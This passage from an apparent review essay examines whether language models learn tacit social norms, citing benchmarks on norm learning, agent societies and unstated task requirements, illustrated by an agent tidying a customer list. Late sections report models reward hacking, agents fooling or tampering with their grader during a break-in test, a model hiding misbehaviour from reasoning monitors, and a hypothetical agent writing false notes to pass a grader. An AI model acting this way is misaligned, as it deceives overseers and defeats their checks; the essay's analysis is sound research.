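Models have also done well at predicting what researchers will find. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a real study's abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was genuine. The models, which are now old, were right about 81 percent of the time, and the neuroscientists about 63 percent. This suggests that models can learn a good deal from a field's literature about which results its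 members would find plausible. But every study in the test had already been published in a journal, so the test didn't measure whether models can judge which studies are worth reading.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Their rejection is a judgment by members of the field, the kind that matters to Collins. However, there were only two cases, and the researchers may have been hard on rival answers to their own questions.

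Collins and Thorne describe some fields as hypernormal, meaning that researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. Work in such a field needs time and money, but researchers don't have to win each other over, so Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules should not contribute. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to subjects at the other extreme, such as the science of Covid lockdowns, where the answer depends partly on what people value and what they will tolerate.

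How settled a subject is may matter less to a model's performance than whether the question makes it plain which knowledge to use. Some evidence does suggest that models do better on settled subjects: ChatGPT 5.1 did well on settled questions about gravitational waves, and the agents failed at open-ended research. But models also went wrong on LIGO's frequency range and on the need to take a car to a car wash, both of which are settled. And they did well at predicting neuroscience results and imitating the manner of maths teachers, although neuroscientists and maths teachers disagree about many things.

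The theory also risks becoming circular, because Collins and Thorne say that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. Anyone can then explain a success by reclassifying the field. To avoid this, before any model was tested, researchers would have to rate how much people in their own fields disagree about methods. Experimenters could then ask models and people in each field to make the same kind of judgment, such as which of two unpublished studies referees will reject. People will find this harder in fields with more disagreement, so lower model scores in those fields would not be enough to confirm the theory. Collins and Thorne would be right if the models fell further behind the people as disagreement grew.

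## Whether human feedback and use amount to socialization

Most of the models in these tests had gone through post-training, so they may have learned some of what they know about norms from people correcting them rather than from reading. Reading would be enough to explain a model's judgment if it judged as well after pretraining alone as it did after post-training. If the judgment appeared only after many people had rated its answers, Collins could say that the model had needed something like socialization.

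### Before and after post-training

The most thorough comparison concerns morals rather than manners. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, which had only been pretrained, with post-trained versions of the same models. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they gave each model short descriptions of wrongs and looked for a direction in its internal activity that distinguished these from other descriptions. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern also lay in that direction.

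All five concerns were distinguishable in all seven base models, though some differences were small, and picking the layer of each model where the difference was largest probably exaggerated them. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others, depending on the developer. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire accordingly, in both base and post-trained models. On the structural reading, this is decent evidence that pretraining alone produces organized moral concepts. But the comparison used ordinary breaches of convention as its baseline, so although it shows that the models can tell cruelty from bad manners, it doesn't show that they know what counts as bad manners.

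*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the base version of the OLMo-3 model gave the wrong action about four percentage points more probability when choosing what to do than when judging the same action. A gap remained after post-training. The paper cautions against comparing the sizes of the two gaps, but the base result suggests that a difference between judging and acting need not come from post-training.

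Post-training can change which standards a model favours. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that it made Llama models more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral models less likely. *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes most of the change in a model's values to training it to imitate demonstrations, and finds that later training on preferences between answers changed them little. The demonstrations were mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values seems to have been a side effect.

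Later training can also remove what a model has learned. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model that had acquired compassion for animals earlier in training scored 60.2 percent on 30 questions about it, and 35.7 percent after further training on general helpfulness. A finished model's failure to show some knowledge is therefore poor evidence that pretraining did not supply it.

No one has tested the same model on everyday norms before and after post-training. Strimling and colleagues, for example, asked only finished commercial models about whistling in elevators and reading in church. A base model may not answer a survey question sensibly, but researchers could write the scenario as a line from a table of survey results and measure the probability the model gives to each rating. Until someone does this, the best guess is still that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining. It is much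 less clear how much post-training helps models use that knowledge.

### Developers and raters as parents

Collins calls post-training "retrospective socialisation", meaning that developers act as surrogate parents and supply by hand the moral compass that the model should have acquired before it learned to read. One of his examples is a request for bomb-making instructions, which an early version of GPT-4 began to answer and a later version refused. Another comes from *Time* magazine, which reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, where poorly paid workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins notes that this works only for judgments that Kenyans share with people in Western countries, which people probably acquire early in life. The same workers would have been much less able to teach a model local norms, such as what people in a particular office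 in Leeds find rude.

He regards all this as a return to old-fashioned AI, in which people put their judgments into the machine by hand. That description fits the ban on bomb-making better than ratings. Raters mostly give examples without stating a rule, and the model has to generalize from them in training. Children also learn a good deal from reactions that nobody explains.

Collins acknowledges that people also receive corrections throughout their lives, but says these build on a basic idea of truth and consistency that people already have. His distinction therefore depends on his account of early childhood, which is speculative. Other differences between raters and parents are easier to establish.

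Parents correct the same child for years, remember what happened last week, and have to live with the result. A rater may see a single exchange and never deal with the model again. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences and use its scores in place of theirs. Someone at the company has to decide which standards the raters should apply, and Collins objects that this leaves the choice of values to the wealthy founders of AI companies, who also decide which members of the public to consult. Parents choose values without a vote too, but only for their own children.

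A child who is rude can lose a friend and usually cares about the loss, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters whether or not anything matters to the model. This difference may not affect performance on a test, but it could matter when nobody is there to correct a mistake. Someone who wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours has a reason to find out what annoyed them, while a model will do so only if its training happened to produce that habit.

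Children can also challenge the rules they are taught. A teenager whose father bans phones at dinner can point out that his father checks his own, and may get the rule changed. What a model writes can affect which reply a rater prefers, but the model has no way to challenge the rater's instructions. It can argue with users and sometimes persuade them, but the conversation does not normally change its parameters unless developers later train on it.

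### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give an account of norms in which people's responses to each other's behaviour matter a great deal. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is a norm if people have a convention of approving of it, or of disapproving of the alternative, and that convention holds among strangers and not only within a family. Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, and their example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on particular cases but have no shared way to state the standard, which is very close to Collins's view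 of the same example.

A later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), explains how individuals follow norms. In this theory, people act by completing patterns, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The theory models a human mind as containing something like a language model, already trained on its culture. People reason deliberately about explicit norms they have in mind at the time, while implicit norms enter long-term memory through experience and mostly work automatically.

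If this is right, pretraining looks closer to human social life than Collins suggests, and a model might learn the patterns from text. But the theory doesn't show that text is enough. It starts with adults who already know their culture, and Leibo and colleagues admit that it explains less about how they learned it, which is the point in dispute.

The definition of a norm also implies that learning the pattern is different from taking part in it. A model might predict exactly who will frown at a man who stands too close, but only the frowns help keep the norm going. Whether a model's own disapproval would count depends on how people treat it. Leibo and colleagues say that membership of a community depends partly on who is doing the recognizing. A station robot that told passengers to stop crowding each other would have no standing if they ignored it, but it would be helping to maintain the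 norm if they stepped back and began to tell others off for the same thing.

So a model could gain standing without any change in its abilities. Collins worries that this will happen without anyone noticing, and that machines will socialize people into the values of whoever controls the machines.

### Learning from other people's reactions

A newcomer to a group can learn its norms by watching others get told off. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this in simulated cafés, shops and similar places, each laid out as a grid. The model spent 200 steps running errands among five to nine simulated characters, all subject to a rule that the model had not been told. The rules were arbitrary, such as which way to walk round the room or where to queue, so that the model could not know them from reading. Anyone who broke the rule got a red X that everyone could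 see. The model then had to complete new errands without once breaking the rule, relying on its final written guess at what the rule was.

Claude Opus 5 managed this 55.3 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 percent. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 percent of the time, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. People reached 88 percent, but that figure counts only the best performance on each rule.

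The models learned most from their own penalties, less from other characters' penalties, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. At one stage, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from characters in other social groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was itself penalized for something.

The set-up may explain part of this, because the model could see only its last ten steps and a permanent list of violations, so harmless moves soon dropped out of view. That does not explain why the model learned less from other characters' violations, which stayed on the list, than from its own. Training a small model on similar rules raised its score on new rules from zero to at most 13.7 percent, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

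*LoSoNA* (2026) also found models slow to adapt to a group's local norms, even though conversation gives richer clues than red crosses. In 38 group conversations, they followed the norm 33.2 percent of the time on average, or 46.1 percent when the prompt said that a repeated local pattern might be relevant. The hint helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 a lot, though not every model. Knowing a society's norms from text therefore seems to be a different ability from learning a new group's norms when joining it.

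### When norms change

Groups keep changing their norms, but a model's parameters don't change after training. Collins thought that learning from the internet gave neural networks a great advantage over hand-written rules in keeping up with such changes. He found it strange that ChatGPT's developers had given up this advantage by ending the training data at 2021. The referee he calls α replied that later models updated themselves continually, and Collins asked how.

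A program can follow new usage without retraining if its input includes that usage. For example, Collins invented a country called "typlop grubston" while writing his paper, and after he had used the name a few times, his word processor began to complete it. Web search and stored notes from earlier conversations help a language model similarly by adding recent text to its prompt.

This should work best for explicit norms, because a search can find a new law or a company's policy on recording meetings. If nobody has stated the new norm, the model has to infer it from examples of what people now do and how others react. The simulated café results suggest that models are not yet good at inferring norms this way, at least when they see only a few steps at a time.

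Retraining exposes a model to newer examples, but decades of older writing dilute their influence. This may be why the simulated music fans in Ma and colleagues' study reproduced outdated links between class and taste. Retraining should capture a sudden change that everyone discusses, such as a court ruling, better than a gradual one that people hardly notice. A proper test would repeat a survey of norms every few years and check whether a model could predict the answers that had shifted since its training, first without search and then with it. Comparing the model with a retrained successor would show how much the new training helped. Good evidence of this kind does not seem to exist yet.

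### A network of AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined about 290,000 posts from the site's first two weeks. They counted an agent as socialized if sustained interaction with other agents changed its behaviour beyond the drift that would have happened anyway.

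The researchers used embeddings to compare what posts on Moltbook were about. On average, agents' later posts were no closer to the centre of all posts on the site than their earlier ones. Agents also did not move towards their own most popular posts any more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it. The researchers concluded that Moltbook showed no robust socialization.

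Two weeks is a short time, and the measurements mostly concern what agents wrote about. Someone who joins a new office may learn when to interrupt and whom to copy into emails while talking about the same things as before. The researchers also looked for changes in wording, but a norm like not interrupting would be hard to detect with either measure.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from a full month of data. They found recurring patterns of posts in 130 of 189 communities. When some agents flooded the site with automated messages for minting tokens, 305 of the 886 posts discussing these messages complained about them. Agents also tended to post more after their most popular post than before it. This result is weak because it would also appear if early posts simply attracted more votes.

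The two studies can be reconciled. People have long complained about spam on forums, so the agents had probably learned to do so from text before they arrived. For a norm to persist, Leibo and colleagues require that disapproval be expressed and that it affect what others do. Feng and colleagues show agents expressing disapproval, but Li and colleagues found little sign of agents responding to feedback.

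Even a clear result would not settle whether a model can belong to a human group. The agents had mostly learned from the same sort of human writing, so they may have had little left to teach each other. If they did develop norms of their own, they would be members of a society of agents, and could still break human norms, such as how to behave at a funeral. If they did not, that would not show much about human groups either, because nobody on Moltbook could correct an agent the way a person brought up in the group would.

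### Rewarding agents as people would

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proposes that agents could learn good conduct in environments that reward what people approve of. In its mathematical model, many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each round, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the rest disappear.

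Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of rounds, and that a share p of the copies chooses the task. If each successful copy leaves m copies, the population is multiplied by mp in those rounds and by m(1 − p) in the others. Its average logarithmic growth per round is

ln m + 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.8. A single copy would do best by always choosing the task, but if all of them did so, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct.

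An agent does not know beforehand how often each choice earns a reward in each kind of situation, so it learns by counting. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when human judgments determine the rewards. Later training can reverse it. Suppose people have rewarded an agent for following a rule in all 100 rounds, and ignore the agent's starting assumptions. If it then trains somewhere that rewards only the task, it will break the rule one time in five after 25 rounds and half the time after 100. If people had rewarded it for 1,000 rounds, it would take another 1,000 to reach one half. The reversal is faster if the agent forgets old experience.

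A built-in prohibition cannot wear off in this way, but it also cannot be unlearned if it is mistaken. Brennan and colleagues also point out that a badly designed environment would socialize agents into bad behaviour just as effectively. They tried the idea on small neural networks and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

They use "socialization" in a much weaker sense than Collins does. If families welcome a joke at one funeral in five, one copy in five tells jokes in their model's ideal population, regardless of who has died. The model allows different frequencies for different situations, so it could treat daughters and undertakers separately, but someone has to sort the situations first. A person brought up in the town can usually tell whether a joke would be welcome at a particular funeral.

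## What models' tacit knowledge would change in specifying agent tasks

Suppose the sales manager of a garden furniture maker tells a colleague, "Tidy the customer list before Monday's mailing." The colleague corrects misspelled names and merges duplicate entries. She also understands many things that the manager would find it odd to have to mention. If he gives the same instruction to an AI agent, here a language model that can open files and send email, he has to decide how much to spell out. His instruction is the agent's task specification, the description of what counts as doing the job well, and it leaves out most of what matters.

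| What the colleague takes as understood | Whose knowledge it is | Could a model get it from text? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete no real customer, and keep a copy of the old list | Society at large | Very probably |
| Get the list ready, but send nothing yet | Society at large | Very probably |
| A father and son with the same name at one address are two customers | Society at large | Very probably |
| If one of two duplicate entries has opted out of mailings, the merged entry has too | People who do mailings | Probably |
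| Keep a record of everyone who has opted out, or the next import may add them again | People who do mailings | Probably |
| "Ring after six" in the name field is a note for the sales team, so move it but don't lose it | This firm | No, though the list contains clues |
| The hotel group gets a personal letter from the director instead of the mailing | This firm | No |

The last column is an educated guess, since nobody has tested models on this list. People have written a great deal about lost files and emails sent too soon, and marketing guides and privacy laws cover opting out, but no public corpus covers the habits of one furniture firm. The agent might work out what the sales team's notes mean from the list, because forty names are followed by similar notes. If only the director knows about the hotel group, someone has to tell the agent or answer its question.

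The seven items are mostly relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms, because anyone at the firm could state them once they thought of them. Knowing what counts as "tidy" is closer to collective tacit knowledge. The sales team may put up with nicknames but hate abbreviated street names, and a colleague who has worked there for a year will recognize a tidy list without being able to define one. A model that supplied the first five items would still save the manager a lot of writing and let him concentrate on what is peculiar to his firm.

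### How contracts work with gaps in them

Employers have always given incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to an AI system's reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side gets for everything the parties might do and everything that might happen. Real contracts almost never do this, because the parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't check some of the conditions the parties care about. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, because no developer can define the right reward for every possible prompt and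 answer.

The main example in the 2018 paper is a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to vases. A person paid per box will walk round the vase, though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or tell others not to hire her, and she might feel ashamed if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the requirement to avoid the vase as an implied term, which norms and courts add to the contract. Both sides know such terms exist, so they can leave some things unstated.

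Implied terms vary with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase hardly matters, unless the patients believe it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore thought it hopeless to build a community's particular norms into a machine. They wanted machines that could predict what a community would judge wrong and count that judgment against an action when choosing what to do.

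Language models have improved prediction much more than choice. Leibo and colleagues recall a problem that safety researchers posed in 2016, about a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The problem seemed hard because a designer would have to write a reward function that distinguished wrappers from phones. A language model already has the information that people want their phones back, and users can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

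The comparison with contracts is less encouraging about why an agent would follow the implied terms. Unlike the person carrying boxes, an agent that sends mail to people who opted out loses nothing, and the firm gets the complaints. Text can teach a model what the implied terms are but can't enforce them, so developers need another way to make the agent give them weight.

### How often models supply what users leave out

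Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured in *What Prompts Don't Say* how often models meet requirements that a developer has not stated. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some of the requirements and omitted the rest, and automatic checks scored the answers. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9 percent for those that apply only under certain conditions.

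The rule about merging an entry that has opted out is conditional in this sense, because it matters only when two duplicates conflict. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to the customer list, although the models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are now old.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, compliance with 5.9 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 percent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. So the manager can't assume that an agent's next version will follow an unwritten rule just because the current one does.

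Stating every requirement can also make models less reliable. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 percent and Llama's to 79.7 percent. Yang and colleagues got better results from Llama by having a program search for the best subset of requirements to state, which also made the prompts more than 40 percent shorter. If a model's tacit knowledge lets it reliably meet some requirements unprompted, leaving those out can help it follow the rest. Anyone writing a specification has to test the model to find out which requirements are safe to omit.

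Agents' mistakes can do more harm than a poor product description. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete active projects or files with no backup. A user who asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor does not want the vendor to read internal comments about pricing. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the scenarios about irreversible harm, with 50.0 percent. In the partial failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, agents often hadn't looked at the calendar or settings that would have revealed the requirement.

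These scores probably understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and they did not let the agents ask questions. They also compared the models with each other rather than with people, who might miss some requirements too.

In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models found a suitable product 51.8 percent of the time on average when shoppers' requests had at most one implicit requirement, and 27.2 percent of the time when they had three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not cause a similar drop.

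*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks with different parts of the instructions removed. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0 percent of runs and kept to its constraints in 98.7 percent. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents still completed 77.5 percent of the tasks, but they kept to the constraints in only 4.7 percent of runs, and every run that completed the task broke at least one constraint.

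This result shows that an agent can finish a job smoothly while breaking every unstated limit, but it doesn't show that the models were ignorant of common norms. A human colleague might not have guessed some of the restrictions either, such as a ban in one scheduling task on looking at certain protected material. Huang and colleagues give no human results for comparison. All 20 combinations of model and harness failed completely, so many of the constraints were probably more like the rule about the hotel group than the rule against deleting customers.

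### Knowing when to ask

A new colleague who doesn't know the firm's habits can ask about them if she realizes she needs to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do the same on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed three to five pieces of information from each task and made sure that an agent could neither guess them nor look them up. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who had the answers.

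Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but under 40 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0 to 17.3 percent. On the programming tasks, even the best model solved only about one in ten. Some gaps were hard to see in advance. Claude asked about 61 percent of the missing items in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. So it is not enough to tell an agent to ask all its questions before it starts.

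Models differ greatly in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Asking more questions does not necessarily help, though. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users give 74 web tasks, phrased in their own words, to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24 percent of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. GPT-6 Astra performed worse on the rephrased tasks than on the originals, and requiring it to ask a question was not enough to restore its performance.

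Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped if someone had answered them. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the same task under full instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised completion from 13.8 to 38.0 percent. When the constraints were missing, it raised compliance only from 4.7 to 9.4 percent, because the agents rarely asked about them. A plausible reason is that an agent can't get far without a goal but can proceed without knowing a constraint. The manager's agent might well ask which list he means, but it has less reason to ask whether anyone on the list should get a letter instead.

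A good result can also hide an agent's failure to ask what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs of tasks in which users had referred to an item ambiguously. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent made its choice. If the manager's agent merges the right two entries by luck, he will trust it too much next time.

### The gap between knowing and acting

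An unstated requirement protects the customer list only if four conditions hold:

1. The model knows the norm.
2. It notices that the norm applies to the entries it is working on.
3. It acts on the norm.
4. Someone can check that it did.

Models' accuracy in predicting everyday norms is mostly evidence about whether they know those norms. Once they know the norms well, improving that knowledge may make little difference to how often they follow them. Suppose a model knows the rule about opting out in 99 percent of cases, notices that the rule applies in 80 percent of those, and acts on it in 90 percent of the cases where it notices. It will follow the rule about 71 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90). Perfect knowledge would raise this to only 72 percent, while perfect noticing would raise it to 89 percent.

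These figures are invented, but researchers could measure real ones for a particular agent. They could ask it whether a firm may write to people who have opted out, then show it two conflicting entries and ask what matters about them, and finally give it the whole list to tidy. An agent that passed the first test but failed the last would not need more instruction about the norm, but it might need a reminder at the right moment or different training.

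*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running software systems, using 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. When agents acted on the wrong target, the most common cause was an ambiguous description of it. Signs of how far the damage could spread, which would make a careful engineer slow down, had only a weak effect on what the agents did. The models presumably had the information that breaking a system everyone uses is worse than breaking a test copy, so they probably failed to notice the signs or to act on them.

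In other cases, a failure to notice is a less likely explanation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had cheated on some of its tasks even though they could say, when asked, that users would not want this. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 during which several hundred agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, but that agents sometimes refused or held back. These models could very likely have said that people disapprove of break-ins.

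Such cases don't show why the agents acted as they did. A model that classifies an action correctly in conversation might not classify it at all during a long task, or it might classify it correctly and carry on because its training rewarded finishing. These explanations call for different remedies, but either way, a model's correct answer to a question about a norm is weak evidence that it will follow the norm during a task.

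Some requirements are easier for the manager to check than others. It takes him a minute to compare the opt-outs before and after. Wrongly merged customers are harder to find, because a son who stops getting the catalogue may never complain. Only someone who knows the firm can tell whether the list is tidy by the firm's standards, and if that person has to read every entry, the agent has saved less work than it seemed to.

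### Leaving the standard to a judge

The manager could try to cover everything by asking the agent to tidy the list "as a competent bookkeeper would". Lawyers write clauses like this because they can't list what competence requires. The clause is useful only to a reader who already knows what competent bookkeepers do, and in a dispute, someone has to decide whether the work met the standard.

By contrast, a program can check a formal specification without exercising judgment. "Every address marked as opted out in the old list is marked as opted out in the new one" is formal, or nearly so. "As a competent bookkeeper would" remains informal even when a model can apply it well. Collins's argument about rules still holds, because nobody has written down how to apply the phrase in every case. The model's judgment substitutes for the missing rules, just as the colleague's did. If models acquired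 a great deal of tacit knowledge, people could give them much shorter and looser specifications, but would still lack a formal account of competence.

Models can still help people make part of a standard explicit. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest requirements by considering how a job could go wrong and looking at faulty answers, and people then chose the requirements that mattered. The manager could likewise ask the agent to list its assumptions before it starts. He would probably recognize a wrong assumption faster than he could write out the right ones. But the list would include only assumptions the model can state, and it would leave out the hotel group, which the model has no information about.

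Training an agent to meet a loose standard takes many judgments of its work, which developers often get from another model. Some give that model a rubric, a list of criteria the work must meet. A rubric for the customer list might require that the agent copied the list before deleting anything and kept every opt-out. It would be harder to write a criterion for "tidy" that didn't leave the decision to the grading model.

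Model graders can be quite accurate. Those that Yang and colleagues used agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time on average. But an error rate of 4.4 percent can matter a lot if good work is rare. Suppose that an agent early in training produces a properly tidied list one time in ten, and that the grader makes a mistake on 4.4 percent of good lists and 4.4 percent of bad ones. It will pass 95.6 percent of the good lists and 4.4 percent of the bad ones, so the share of passes that go to bad lists is

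(0.9 × 0.044) / (0.9 × 0.044 + 0.1 × 0.956) ≈ 0.29

More than a quarter of the rewards would then go to bad work. If the errors were random, training would still favour good lists, because a good list would be far more likely to pass. The danger is greater if the grader's errors follow a pattern. If it tends to pass any list with a confident note saying that all opt-outs are intact, training will reward the note, and the agent can learn to write it whether or not it is true. As such notes become more common, the grader's original accuracy on ordinary lists becomes a less reliable guide to its accuracy on lists with notes.

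A language model used as a grader may miss the same things as the agent. Strimling and colleagues found that different models' errors about everyday norms tended to go in the same direction. If neither model notices that moving "Ring after six" has deleted it, the grader will approve the mistake every time.

Some evidence suggests that detailed criteria help. Yang and colleagues improved prompts for Llama with an automatic optimizer, which tries new wordings and keeps those that score well. When a model gave each answer a single overall score, the optimizer improved results on two of the three tasks and made the third, travel advice, slightly worse. When each requirement had a separate check, the optimizer improved results on all three. However, the same checks guided the optimizer and measured the final results, so part of the advantage may come from fitting the checks' quirks. The experiment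 also tested only prompt changes, not retraining.

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on rewards that depended on another model's judgments. The grader decided whether each of the agent's questions was about a piece of missing information. The score combined the share of questions that were relevant with the share of missing items that the agent found, so the agent could not score well by asking about everything. An agent that found 80 percent of the missing items by asking 50 questions, of which 8 percent were relevant, would score only 14.5 percent. After training, the agent asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on. So model-graded rewards can teach something useful, at least when the designers have anticipated the obvious way to cheat and the grader only has to match questions to a list.

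Brennan and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to exploit coding tests went on to behave badly in unrelated safety tests. In another experiment, researchers penalized misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A grader that rewarded the appearance of good judgment about opt-outs could go wrong in the same way.

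Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who gave the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on things harder to measure, so a fixed salary might work better. An agent rewarded for each duplicate it removed would have a similar incentive to merge the father with the son.

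Fixed checks can also penalize good judgment. In 11.2 percent of the cases that lost points in the study by Li and colleagues, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to, and the checker counted this as a failure. One simulated user asked for a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and she rated it five out of five, but the checker required a sent offer. Training on that checker would have taught the agent to send it. The manager, who wants nothing sent before Monday, would have reason to worry about an agent trained that way.

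### When to write the rule down

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, is a specification of how the company wants Claude to behave. It relies openly on judgment, saying that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It also says that the accumulated record of human culture and practice, which Claude can draw on through its training, is a far better ethical resource than anything the company could write. This is close to saying that the model already has most of the relevant knowledge and the document only needs to direct it.

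That is a reasonable claim about knowledge of norms shared across society. It is less helpful for the norms of a single company, which the human record doesn't contain, and it doesn't settle whether Claude will act on what it has learned. The constitution also doesn't rely on judgment for everything. It lists a few things Claude must never do, and it accepts firm rules where mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does.

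One argument for such rules is that even a small failure rate adds up over many mailings. An agent that respected every opt-out in 99 percent of weekly mailings would still have about a 41 percent chance of at least one failure over a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), if the failures were independent. Depending on the law, one failure might bring a fine.

In Brennan and colleagues' mathematical model, an agent that weighs a rule against the value of finishing its task will break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it. A hard prohibition holds however valuable the task is. They conclude that a prohibition can be worth having where a single violation could cause people to stop using the agent altogether. It still has to prohibit the right thing, since a ban on changing any entry that has opted out would stop the agent from correcting a misspelled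 name.

The tests of long prompts show that models sometimes don't follow rules written into the prompt. For Monday's mailing, the firm could set its email software to reject any address on the opt-out register, and it could deny the agent permission to send anything or to delete entries from the original list. The manager would then tell the agent about the sales team's notes and the hotel group, and ask it to list proposed merges. He probably wouldn't need to tell it that fathers and sons are different people, since he would see that mistake among the merges. He or someone else at the firm would still have to look at the list to find out whether it was tidy.
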